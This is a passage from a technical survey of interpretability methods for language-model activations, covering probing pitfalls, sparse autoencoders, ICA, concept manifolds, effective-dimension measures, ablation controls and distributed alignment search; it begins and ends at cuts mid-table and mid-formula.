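| Redundant: every coordinate has a gap of 3 | 93% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Joint: parity of ten independent ±1 values | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Random subsets alone do not clearly separate the concentrated code from the spread one, since both curves rise gradually. The best single coordinate does separate them, giving 93 percent in the concentrated code and 68 percent in the spread code. However, Gurnee and colleagues note that a search for the sparsest probe can overlook important neurons that duplicate those already chosen. They recommend removing the chosen neurons and searching again.

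A probe that works on a random subset of coordinates is weak evidence of redundancy when the axes are arbitrary, as they largely are in a residual stream. Suppose a property lies along one random direction in 2,304 dimensions, with its two class means 10 standard deviations apart and equal noise in all directions. A random tenth of the coordinates keeps about a tenth of the squared gap, so the means are still 3.2 standard deviations apart and a probe can reach 94 percent accuracy. Any property with such a wide gap will look redundant in these coordinates, even if it lies along only one direction.

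Parity needs a nonlinear probe, because logistic regression learns nothing even from all ten coordinates. A small neural network probe can learn the parity of a few coordinates, but the probe may be computing the parity itself. If an activation contains ten independent yes-or-no features, their parity can always be computed from them, even if the network being studied never computes it. One control is to train the same probe on an earlier layer or on a network with random weights. If it does equally well there, its success is weak evidence about what the later layers have learned. Testing whether the network uses what a probe finds requires interventions.

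Linear probes can also overfit. The activations of Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 dimensions, and Kantamneni and colleagues trained on at most 1,024 examples. With more dimensions than examples, a linear probe can almost always fit any labelling of the training data, so only its accuracy on new examples counts. Choosing latents carries a similar risk. If 131,000 latents were independent, roughly Gaussian and unrelated to the label, the best of them would still appear to separate the two classes in 1,024 balanced examples by about 0.28 standard deviations. That is nearly the gap in the example with 100 coordinates, and it would vanish on new data. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels shows how much of a result comes from chance.

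Testing a probe on new examples does not reveal a flaw that they share with the training data. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the non-politician examples are names of people in other professions, the probe may detect "political" rather than "politician". If they are random words, it may detect "person" instead.

Kantamneni and colleagues found several such flaws in their tasks. One latent separated AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but mainly by responding to punctuation, since the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. Another latent reached about 0.99 on three news topics, apparently by tracking text length. The latent for "living room" was nearly perfect in English but fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test phrases into French. In all these cases, a single latent seemed to carry the property because the data contained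 a shortcut or covered only part of the property's meaning. Matching the classes for length and final token, and testing in a second language or format, would expose many of these cases.

### Equal error, different readouts

A probe on SAE latents may also fail because the SAE has dropped the property. Suppose that one coordinate of an activation is +1 for formal text and −1 for informal text, and a second coordinate encodes past or present tense in the same way. An SAE that can use only one latent per activation could keep either coordinate. Either choice leaves half of the variance unexplained, but the choice determines whether tense or formality is lost completely.

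In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) proves that two reconstructions with equal error and equal sparsity can preserve different readouts, even when neither loses a coordinate. The "decoder" in the title is a linear readout fitted to the activations, not the autoencoder's own decoder. The proof compares readouts fitted by ridge regression, which minimises the average squared error plus $\lambda$ times the squared length of the weight vector.

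One SAE might reconstruct the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) as (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and another as (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Each uses one latent per activation and has a total squared error of 0.25. Suppose a label is 1 for the first activation and 0 for the second. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a readout fitted to the original activations predicts 0.5 for the first, because the penalty shrinks the weights. A readout fitted to the first SAE's reconstructions predicts 0.69, while one fitted to the second SAE's still predicts 0.5. For the opposite label, the second SAE changes the prediction and the first does not. Averaged over the two labels, the SAEs are equally faithful, but each preserves the predictions for a different label.

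Deshpande counts any change in the readout's predictions as distortion. In this example, the prediction of 0.69 is therefore distorted, even though it is closer to the correct value of 1. Without the ridge penalty, both readouts would be perfect, so there would be no distortion.

To reduce this distortion in practice, Deshpande adds a term to the SAE's training loss. For groups of activations, the term compares the ridge predictions from the originals with those from the reconstructions, using random numbers as targets. This changes which losses are expensive. If $s$ is the total squared size of the activations along some direction and $n$ the number of activations, dropping the direction costs $s$ in reconstruction error. In the simplified case without sparsity, the cost to the readouts is

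$$\left(\frac{s}{s + n\lambda}\right)^2$$

With $n\lambda = 1$, omitting a direction with $s = 100$ adds ten times as much reconstruction error as omitting one with $s = 10$, but the losses to the readouts are 0.98 and 0.83. An ordinary SAE can therefore drop a weak direction with little added reconstruction error, even when a probe could read it well. It is especially likely to lose information spread thinly over many dimensions, whether or not those dimensions have preferred axes. Delisle and Tan cite a related result by Saraswatula and Klindt, who found that rescaling all principal components to equal variance before training improved sparse probing but worsened reconstruction.

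Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, each with 16,384 latents and about 32 active per token. The SAEs in each pair differed only in whether they were trained with the extra term. The term reduced distortion on new activations by 10.6 to 11.4 percent and reconstruction error very slightly. The distortion percentages measure how closely the readouts' predictions match the original ones, and do not translate into gains in accuracy on any task. The new SAEs did clearly better than the ordinary ones on 67 to 69 percent of random targets and clearly worse on 9 to 10 percent. When GPT-2 ran on the new SAEs' reconstructions, its predictions on ordinary text stayed slightly closer to the original ones than with the ordinary SAEs, but it was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate on a test of choosing the right name in a sentence.

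The extra term did not help probes restricted to a few latents. Deshpande compared one pair of SAEs for Pythia 160M on the 113 tasks, grouped into 60 families. With five latents, the average AUC was 0.004 lower for the SAE trained with the extra term (95 percent interval 0.001 to 0.007 lower), and there was no gain with one or two latents either. One pair is too few to show that the new objective generally makes such probes worse. But the result is consistent with the objective, which rewards keeping a property readable from the whole reconstruction and does not reward concentrating it in a few latents.

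## Testing the shape of the activations: non-Gaussianity, curvature and dimension

A probe needs labels for a property that the researcher has already chosen. But the strong claim is about the shape of a cloud of activations, which we can study without labels. In a cloud without preferred axes, the values have the same distribution along every direction, whereas sparse features should make the distribution differ along some directions.

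### Why random directions look Gaussian

A feature that is usually absent produces a distribution along its own direction with a tall peak at zero and occasional large values. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus the bell curve's value of 3, measures this. If a feature is nonzero on one percent of tokens, and always 1 or −1 there, its excess kurtosis is 97.

A random direction mixes many such features. Suppose an activation is the sum of $m$ independent features with equal variance and excess kurtosis $\kappa$. Along a random unit vector $u$, feature $i$ has the weight $w_i = \langle u, v_i\rangle$, and the excess kurtosis of the sum is

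$$\kappa\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2} \approx \frac{3\kappa}{m}$$

With 10,000 features like the one above, this is about 0.03. A plot of the values would look like a bell curve even though every feature is sparse.

Superposition also makes activations along the features' directions look more Gaussian. If the 10,000 features share 1,000 dimensions, a reading along one feature's direction includes a small contribution from every other feature. Together these contributions have about ten times the variance of the feature, which lowers the excess kurtosis from 97 to about 0.8. That is still nearly 30 times the value for a random direction, and a million tokens are enough to detect the difference. A feature's direction may therefore look nearly Gaussian by itself and stand out only in comparison with random directions.

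Projections onto random directions can look Gaussian under almost any code, even when the features are not independent. Suppose every activation is one of 1,000 perpendicular unit vectors, the sparsest code possible. Its inner product with a random direction is then one of that direction's 1,000 coordinates, which follow a bell curve. More generally, projections onto most directions look Gaussian if the activations have similar lengths and most pairs are nearly perpendicular.

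Conversely, activations can have heavy tails even when the code has no preferred axes. If a tenth of the activations in a round cloud were three times as long as the rest, the excess kurtosis would be 5.3 along every direction, but the cloud would still be rotationally symmetric. Evidence against this symmetry has to come from differences between directions.

### What ICA finds in language models

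*ICA Lens* found that ICA axes were the least Gaussian directions in three small language models, followed by SAE atoms and then random directions. For each layer, the researchers collected a million residual-stream activations and rescaled each to length one to remove the effect of unequal lengths. They then centred and whitened the activations so that every direction had the same variance. After whitening, only a rotation remains to be chosen, and the FastICA algorithm searches for the one whose coordinates are least Gaussian.

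These axes differ from the 32,768 random directions tested per layer, which rules out a fully symmetric cloud. The activations could still contain a smaller symmetric subspace, for which ICA would return arbitrary axes with excess kurtosis near zero. The published plots show only the median and the middle half of the directions, so they could miss a subspace that accounts for less than a quarter of the axes.

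The researchers also audited 150 randomly chosen individual axes, 50 per model, and gave 127 of them high-confidence labels. One axis in GPT-2 responded to the word "after". Its value was −22.7 at "after" in "The puppy ran after the ball", but only 1.5 when "through" replaced that word. A second expert tested each of the 127 labels with prompts that should activate the axis and similar ones that should not, and judged 121 labels supported and 6 partly supported.

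The "after" axis had an excess kurtosis of 298, and most others were also far from Gaussian. But nine of the 150 had values between 0.2 and 1.2, and only one of these nine received a high-confidence label, compared with 126 of the other 141. A symmetric subspace should produce hard-to-label axes with low kurtosis. The nine values are too far above zero to be sampling error, but dividing the activations by their lengths could explain them. If other features make the lengths vary by about 20 percent, this rescaling gives a Gaussian subspace an excess kurtosis of about 0.5. The nine axes could also be mixtures of sparse features, since ICA finds at most one axis per dimension and cannot separate all features in superposition.

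The audit found nine such axes in a sample of 150, or 6 percent, but the true share could be higher because the sample included only axes that had stopped moving during fitting. FastICA adjusts its axes until they settle, and in a symmetric subspace nothing fixes their directions, so they may keep moving. The researchers accepted a layer if 95 percent of its axes had settled. If too few settled, they halved the number of axes and tried again, which left some dimensions undescribed. But slow convergence can have other causes. In GPT-2, rescaling the activations raised the number of layers in which every axis settled from 2 to 8 out of 12.

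Searching for non-Gaussian axes also favours features of single words. To measure how much preceding text each axis depends on, the researchers cut the text to its last few tokens, from one up to eleven, and recorded the shortest version in which the axis was again among the 15 strongest, with the same sign. Axes that depended on more context tended to have lower kurtosis, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. Topic and tone often depend on long stretches of text, so this method may miss any axes they have.

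Comparing ICA with principal component analysis (PCA) helps show whether the ICA axes are meaningful. When ICA keeps all dimensions, both methods describe the same space with different axes. If the cloud of activations were symmetric, probes restricted to a few coordinates should work equally well with either set of axes. Across eight data sets and two layers per model, probes on a few ICA coordinates consistently did better than probes on PCA coordinates, and about as well as probes on public SAEs. Some axes are therefore better than others, at least for the properties in those data sets.

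The researchers also set to zero the coordinates most closely associated with a class of texts, such as world news. They measured how much this weakened the probe for that class and how much it disturbed the probes for other classes. ICA was more selective than SAEs when the researchers removed a small or medium number of coordinates, but SAEs matched or overtook it when they removed more. This test measures the effect on probes, not on the model's output, and the researchers warn that its results can depend on the benchmark's settings.

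### Circles and other irreducible features

ICA looks for single axes, but some features may need several dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, a separate study from the one on SAE errors, proposed a definition of such features. They define a feature as a function that assigns a point in $d_f$ dimensions to every input on which the feature is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift divides its coordinates into two groups, $a$ and $b$, that meet at least one of two conditions:

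- The groups are independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- The feature is a mixture of two cases that never overlap, and in one of them $b$ is always zero. A code with a separate axis for each breed of dog is an example.

The feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift achieves this. Real data never satisfy the conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores:

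$$S(f) = \min I(a;b), \qquad M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,c}\; P\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(v\cdot f + c)^2\right]}\right)$$

The separability index $S$ is the smallest mutual information between the two groups that any rotation can achieve. It is zero if some rotation makes the groups independent. The mixture index $M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band. If two features on perpendicular axes are equally common and never active together, at least half of the points lie on a single line, so $M_\epsilon$ is at least 50 percent. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, $M_\epsilon$ is about 22 percent for points spread evenly around a circle and 8 percent for a round Gaussian cloud.

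To find candidates for irreducible features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE atoms that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined their principal components. The days of the week and the months each formed a circle in the correct order in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and so did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. The weekday points had a higher separability index and a lower mixture index than typical groups, as an irreducible feature should. The coordinates of points on a circle are never independent, however the axes are rotated, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

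By contrast, a round Gaussian cloud is reducible in endlessly many ways, because its coordinates are independent whichever axes we choose. Engels and colleagues themselves give the normal distribution as an example of a separable feature. Irreducibility and the absence of preferred axes are therefore different properties, and all four combinations are possible:

| | Preferred axes | No preferred axes |
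|---|---|---|
| **Reducible** | Two independent sparse features | Round Gaussian cloud |
| **Irreducible** | Points along a parabola | Points spread evenly around a circle |

A search for irreducible features would therefore miss a Gaussian subspace. It would classify the subspace as a set of one-dimensional features, without showing that a rotated set would be just as good. A circle of weekdays isn't an example of the strong claim either, since that claim is about subspaces with many dimensions.

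### Manifolds and how SAEs cover them

Circles are a simple case of a manifold, a smooth curve or surface. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, model an activation as a sum of points from a few manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i)$$

Here $S$ is the small set of manifolds active on an input, $m_i$ is a position on manifold $i$, and $f_i$ maps that position into activation space. If every manifold is a ray starting from zero, the model is the usual sum of feature directions. Bhalla and colleagues use it to make the question precise, and do not claim that networks follow it exactly.

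In their terms, an SAE captures a manifold if one small group of atoms, with no more atoms than the manifold's span has dimensions, can reconstruct every point on it. Otherwise the SAE tiles the manifold. They distinguish two forms of tiling. In shattering, different regions use almost entirely different atoms. In dilution, the sets of active atoms overlap, but no small group can reconstruct the whole manifold.

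Their recovery theorem applies to a manifold in a $k$-dimensional subspace spanned by some $k$ atoms of the dictionary, provided the largest cosine between any two atoms in the dictionary is below $1/(2k-1)$. If the SAE's reconstruction error is also low, an ideal sparse code over the same dictionary captures the manifold with an error of similar size. For a circle, which spans two dimensions, the largest cosine must be below 1/3. A dictionary that tiles the circle with sixteen atoms fails this condition because neighbouring atoms have a cosine of 0.92.

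The theorem is no use for subspaces of many dimensions. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, even the best arrangement of 32,768 atoms has some pair with a cosine of at least 0.0146, which limits $k$ to 34. With randomly directed atoms, the largest cosine would be about 0.1, which limits $k$ to 5. The theorem also assumes an ideal code, whereas an SAE's latents cannot be negative. A circle centred on zero therefore needs at least three atoms, one more than the number of dimensions it spans.

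Bhalla and colleagues tested these ideas on artificial activations in 128 dimensions, built from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, spirals and Möbius strips. They trained SAEs with 512 latents and varied how many were active. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active latents. When fewer were active, unrelated manifolds shared atoms, and when more were active, several redundant atoms responded at each point, which diluted the manifolds.

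They then trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and studied concepts such as temperature, colour, age and weekday. To find these manifolds, they inserted different values of a concept into fixed sentence templates and applied PCA to the activations. Because little else varies in such templates, PCA is likely to show a curve for any concept the network represents smoothly. For each manifold, they added latents in order of how much each one improved the manifold's reconstruction. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold spans, which they interpret as dilution.

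Some of these latents were not arbitrary patches. When the SAEs were applied to representations of years, most learned some latents for the last digit, which were active every ten years, and others for the decade. Together, a last digit and a decade give a short, meaningful description of a year. The network may therefore represent years partly through separate features for their digits, even though the years also form a smooth curve.

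Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds also explain why SAEs trained from different starting points learn different atoms, since many tilings cover a manifold equally well. This explanation works poorly for a low-dimensional manifold, where atoms from different runs match by chance. Even if two SAEs each have only four atoms, spaced evenly around the same circle, every atom of one has a cosine of at least 0.71 with an atom of the other, so all of them would count as shared under the earlier threshold of 0.7. Arbitrary tilings produce many unmatched atoms only if the tiled region spans many dimensions or the atoms also point partly outside it.

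Since many latents may cover one manifold, a researcher needs a way to group them. Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model from physics, which describes how units that are either on or off influence each other. They set $s_i$ to 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if it is not, and fit

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The terms $h_i$ account for how often each latent is active. The couplings $J_{ij}$ measure how strongly two latents are linked after controlling for all the others. Latents that capture a manifold together have positive couplings. Those that shatter it have negative couplings because they are rarely active together, and dilution produces couplings of both signs.

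One comparison tested five similarity measures on the three main latents for each of three manifolds. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the manifolds best, while cosine similarity between atoms, the basis of the earlier search for circles, failed to separate them. This was a small test, with only nine latents. When applied to a whole SAE without labels, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one related to measurement uncertainty in scientific texts.

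The same search would probably also group the arbitrary atoms that cover a round cloud, since those atoms would also be active on related inputs. Such a group would look much like a diluted manifold. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to estimate how many dimensions the group's reconstructed points fill.

### Measuring effective dimension

Activations almost never lie exactly in a low-dimensional subspace, so simply counting the directions with nonzero variance is not very useful. Two common alternatives start from the variances $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ along the principal components. The participation ratio (PR) and the stable rank (SR) are

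$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}, \qquad \text{SR} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\lambda_1}$$

Both equal $m$ if $m$ variances are equal and the rest are zero. For the variances 4, 2, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is $8^2/22$, or about 2.9, and the stable rank is $8/4 = 2$. The effective rank, this time computed from each component's share of the variance, is about 3.4. The stable rank is lowest because it depends heavily on the largest variance.

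The choice of measure matters more when there are many small variances alongside a large one. With one variance of 7.5 and fifteen of 1, the stable rank is 3, the participation ratio is 7.1 and the effective rank is 11.5. Data with a stable rank of 3 can therefore occupy more than three dimensions.

None of the three measures can distinguish a round cloud from sparse features. All three equal 100 both for a round cloud in 100 dimensions and for the earlier example of 100 perpendicular features with one active at a time.

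### Blocks instead of single atoms

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used such measures to study how many dimensions a concept needs. They replaced the single atoms of an SAE with blocks of $b$ directions. Only a few blocks are active on each input, but an active block can use any combination of its directions, with positive or negative strengths. The method selects blocks by the length of their codes, so rotating the axes within a block makes no difference. A block can therefore represent a subspace with no particular choice of axes.

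On artificial sums of known manifolds, the blocks explained 93 to 97 percent of the variance of each manifold's contribution, while an ordinary SAE scored in the same way explained about 53 percent. The data consisted of the low-dimensional manifolds that the blocks are designed for, so this result shows that the method works when its assumptions hold.

Fel and colleagues then applied three versions of the method to the last layer of DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, whose activations have 768 dimensions. To choose a block size, they estimated how many bits each code takes to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Specifying which parts are active takes fewer bits with blocks. Naming 8 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 81 bits, while naming 32 active atoms out of 16,384 takes about 330. But larger blocks require more numbers to describe positions within them. The total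 number of bits was lowest for blocks of two to four dimensions in one version and one to three in another.

They also measured how much of a block the network's activations fill. The average stable rank levelled off at around three, even when blocks had sixteen dimensions. If the activations formed a round cloud, an active block of sixteen perpendicular directions should have a stable rank near 16, because neither the cloud nor the selection by length favours any direction within a block. The much lower measured value is evidence against most blocks containing round clouds.

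The other measures are less clear. At a block size of sixteen, the effective rank in two of the three versions was about ten, or 60 to 66 percent of the available dimensions. These blocks were therefore far from three-dimensional, although their strongest directions accounted for much of the variance. In the third version, which puts an $\ell_1$-like penalty on block lengths, the effective rank was less than three, or about 17 percent. All three versions used the same activations, so the training method strongly influences how many dimensions a concept appears to have.

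The average could also hide a minority of blocks with many dimensions. If 5 percent of the blocks had a stable rank of 16 and the others 2.3, the average would be about 3. A large dictionary has enough blocks for such a minority to cover a substantial subspace. The measurements also describe only what the blocks reconstruct. A cloud of several hundred dimensions could remain mostly in the reconstruction error, because covering it would take more active blocks than the method allows.

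The results are therefore evidence against many high-dimensional concepts in the reconstructed part of DINOv3's activations, but much weaker evidence against a single high-dimensional subspace alongside them. They also may not apply to language models. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would fit language poorly, just as single directions fit manifolds poorly. Adding an artificial Gaussian block to real activations, the control suggested earlier, would also show whether the blocks' measured dimension rises when such a subspace is present.

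Even an accurate measure of dimension would not settle the question, because a curve described by a single coordinate can span several dimensions. In InceptionV1, an older vision model, Fel and colleagues found one block that represents the orientation of curved lines. As the orientation turns through 360 degrees, the block's activation follows a closed loop. Only 59 percent of its variance came from a simple circle. Another 18 and 12 percent came from components that go around two and three times, each in its own plane. If the variance is split evenly within each plane, the participation ratio over all components, including the remaining ones, gives this single angle an effective dimension of about 5.

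With fifty such components of equal strength, the loop traced by one angle would have equal variance in each of 100 dimensions. PCA would find the same variances in a round cloud, but the distances between points would differ. A large sample from the loop contains pairs of points very close together, because nearby angles have nearby activations. In a round cloud of 100 dimensions, the nearest of 10,000 other points is typically about 78 percent as far away as an average one. Noise or other features active on the same inputs could hide this contrast, so the test works best on inputs that vary in a single property.

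## Testing by intervention: which dimensions the model uses

A subspace can hold information that has no effect on the model's output. The residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote until another layer overwrites it, so a property that mattered in layer 5 may still be readable in layer 20. A probe may also compute a property that the model never computes, as in the parity example. To find out whether a model uses a subspace, researchers change the activation there and measure how the output changes.

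Ablation removes part of an activation, usually by replacing it with its average over many inputs, and tests whether the model needs that part. Activation patching copies part of the activation from one run of the model, the source, into another, the base. Suppose the base prompt is "Which country is Paris in?" and the source prompt is "Which country is Tokyo in?" If copying ten dimensions makes the model answer "Japan" to the base prompt, those ten dimensions are enough to change the answer. Copying a whole activation inserts values from a real run, whereas steering along a straight line can push an activation off the curve where it normally lies.

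### Damage curves

A damage curve shows how much a behaviour degrades as a researcher ablates one direction after another from a candidate subspace. If the property has a sparse code, removing a few directions should cause most of the degradation, whereas if the whole subspace encodes it, each removal should cause about the same amount.

The result depends heavily on the choice of axes. The table gives three artificial cases in which a subspace has 100 dimensions with equal variance. It shows how much of the signal is lost after 1, 10 and 50 removals, where the signal is the total variance along the directions that later layers read.

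| What later layers read | Random axes | Most damaging axes |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | 1%, 10%, 50% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Ten perpendicular directions, separately | 1%, 10%, 50% | 10%, 100%, 100% |
| All 100 dimensions equally | 1%, 10%, 50% | 1%, 10%, 50% |

Random axes give the same average loss in all three cases, so a gradual loss along them is no evidence of a distributed code. A gradual loss along the most damaging axes is much more informative, but the researcher has to search for those axes, for instance by following the gradient of the behaviour.

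Even then, if the behaviour used 100 sparse features equally often, averaging over many inputs would produce the last row of the table. The researcher can tell the two codes apart by plotting a separate curve for each input, removing the axes with the largest components first. When at most ten features are active on an input, removing ten axes eliminates the signal if the axes match the features. In a round cloud, removing ten axes leaves about 56 percent of the signal, whichever orthogonal axes the researcher uses.

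Accuracy is a poor measure of damage because it can hide a gradual loss. Suppose an attention head chooses between two tokens by their inner products with a 100-dimensional Gaussian vector. The right token has the same coordinates as that vector, and the wrong token has independent ones. Removing 90 dimensions shrinks the average gap between the two scores by 90 percent, but the head still chooses correctly 99.5 percent of the time. A plot of accuracy would stay flat and then drop sharply, although every dimension contributed equally. A continuous quantity, such as the difference in log probability between the right and wrong answers, is better to plot.

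### Controls

A large loss may only mean that the ablation moved the activation a long way. Researchers can check this by ablating random subspaces with the same number of dimensions and the same total variance. Matching the number of dimensions alone is not enough, because a few directions often hold most of the variance and a random subspace will largely miss them.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, used a similar control for SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B. In one task, the prompt assigned labels to arbitrary words, and the model had to give the right label for a new list. On examples that the model had answered correctly, ablating nine latents of one SAE lowered accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent. Ablating nine other latents with similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6 percent on average. The nine latents therefore matter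 for this task far more than their activity alone would explain. (Zeroing latents can also do damage by breaking a cancellation between atoms, so a matched control should include atoms with similar overlaps.)

The search for damaging axes can overfit, just as the selection of latents for a probe can. Researchers should therefore choose the axes and their order on one set of inputs and measure the damage on another, preferably with different wording and topics.

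To show that the damage is specific to the property, researchers also need to measure behaviours that should not depend on it, such as predicting ordinary text. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) includes such a comparison in its test of truth directions, measuring how much more an intervention changes the log probability of correct tokens than that of random tokens. An intervention that only disrupts the model should affect both.

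A small loss can also be misleading, because the code may be redundant and later layers may recover the information from another position or another part of the activation. To look for such backup pathways, a researcher can test whether a probe recovers the property in later layers after the ablation. The researcher can also hold the outputs of later components at their values from the original run. If the damage then grows, those components had been compensating for the ablation.

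### Distributed alignment search

Instead of testing axes one at a time, researchers can learn a subspace whose contents control the behaviour. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a method for this called distributed alignment search (DAS). It starts with a simple algorithm that might describe what the network does, and looks for a place where the network stores one of the algorithm's variables:

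1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and use the algorithm to work out what the output should be if the variable took its value from the source.
2. Rotate both activations with a matrix $R$, replace the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the source, and rotate the result back.
3. Continue the base run from the changed activation, and adjust $R$ by gradient descent so that the output moves closer to the algorithm's answer. The network's own weights stay fixed.
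4. On new pairs of inputs, measure the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy.
5. Repeat the search for different values of $k$.

Geiger and colleagues use a network that computes whether two bits are both 1 to show why a rotation is needed. Its hidden layer rotates the bits $x_1$ and $x_2$ by 20 degrees, giving $h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2$ and $h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$. The network outputs yes when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. The hidden values are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base input (0, 1) and (0.60, 1.28) for the source input (1, 1). Copying only $h_1$ from source to base gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the network outputs no. But an algorithm that stores the bits separately would output yes, because copying the first bit would give it two ones. If we undo the rotation first, each coordinate is one of the bits.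 Copying the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), which rotates back to (0.60, 1.28), and the network outputs yes.

Geiger and colleagues found subspaces with an accuracy of 100 percent in two trained networks. One network received four items and judged whether the first two matched if and only if the last two matched. The other judged whether one sentence implied another that differed in a single word, for example "dog" and "mammal". In the second network, the subspace for the relation between the two words contained separate representations of the words. A perfect score therefore does not prove that the network has computed the variable, because swapping everything needed to compute it has the same effect.

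With $P$ standing for the $k$ learned directions, the swap is

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + PP^\top\left(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}\right)$$

Rotating the directions within their subspace leaves $PP^\top$ unchanged, as in the earlier proof for autoencoders without sparsity. DAS can therefore find a subspace and estimate its size, but it can't show whether the subspace has preferred axes.

The curve of accuracy against $k$ should depend on the code. One dimension can be enough for a yes-or-no property that later layers read linearly, whatever the shape of the cloud. A property with a hundred independent degrees of freedom should need many more. For the parity of ten coordinates, swapping nine leaves the accuracy at 50 percent, and only swapping all ten brings it to 100 percent. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces the manual search over $k$ with a learned mask that determines how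 many dimensions to swap.

In two recent experiments, the effect of intervening on a subspace grew quite differently with its dimension. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) studied how models choose between an object's value in reality and its value in another setting, such as a painting. Subspaces of at most four dimensions gave full control over this choice. But in Qwen 2.5 3B, a swap along one random direction already produced the target answer 55 to 58 percent of the time, so only the improvement beyond that counts as evidence for these subspaces. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), patching larger subspaces restored more of a model's performance, and always more than patching random subspaces of the same dimension. This gradual rise is consistent with a distributed code, but also with a group of separate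 features that all help with the task.

### Dormant pathways and unrestricted maps

A swap can change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) shows how. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when a property is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer uses this coordinate. Later layers do use the second coordinate, but it is 0 on every input. Swapping the whole activation from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) therefore has no effect on the output. But swapping only the component along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ changes (−1, 0) to (0, 1). This changes the output because the second coordinate is now 1, so the direction appears to be where the model stores the property.

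Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, note that Wu and colleagues dispute this interpretation of one published case. Their own answer is to compare every learned swap with a swap of the whole activation, which involves no training. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base activations and $g$ the gradient of the output measure. For small changes, the effect of a swap along a unit vector $d$ is

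$$e(d) \approx (g \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

The effects along a complete set of perpendicular axes add up to $g \cdot \Delta$, the effect of swapping all dimensions. So swapping some dimensions can have a larger effect than swapping all of them only if the remaining dimensions change the output in the opposite direction. In the two-coordinate example, swapping along the direction (1, −1) divided by $\sqrt{2}$ changes the second coordinate by −1, which exactly cancels the apparent effect.

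For a single pair of inputs, the largest effect that one direction can have, relative to swapping everything, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $g$ and $\Delta$, assumed to be less than 90 degrees. At 60 degrees the ratio is 1.5, and at about 78 degrees it is 3. Such ratios do occur. On a movie review task with Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that a direction learned with the usual training loss, applied just before the output, had three times the effect of replacing the whole input. When they trained the direction to match the whole-input effect instead of rewarding ever larger ones, the result came close to that target across fourteen models.

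A curve that reaches full effect at a small $k$ may underestimate how many dimensions the model uses, because the search may have found a direction to which the output is unusually sensitive, while the normal effect comes from many others. Researchers can guard against this by training the subspace to reproduce the effect of swapping the whole activation, and then swapping everything except that subspace. If the subspace accounts for the effect, this second swap should change the output very little.

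The other main objection concerns the map between the network and the algorithm. DAS uses a rotation, but the underlying theory doesn't require the map to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, arbitrarily powerful maps can match any network to any algorithm. Such a map can perform the algorithm's computation itself, so a perfect score with one is not evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

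Restricting the map to rotations removes this freedom but assumes that networks store variables linearly. In support of the restriction, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out that no pretrained language model was known to store such a variable nonlinearly. However, some small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store variables this way. The lack of examples from language models is also weak evidence if most researchers have looked only with linear maps. The restriction matters less for codes without preferred axes, because a rotation can find the whole subspace.

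### The representation of truth

The truth of a statement is a useful test case because researchers have studied it with both probes and interventions. According to *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that a linear classifier trained on affirmative and negated statements about one topic also worked on other topics. A classifier trained only on affirmative statements failed on negated ones.

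Bürger and colleagues explain this failure with two directions. They approximate the activation for a statement on topic $i$ as

$$a \approx \mu_i + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

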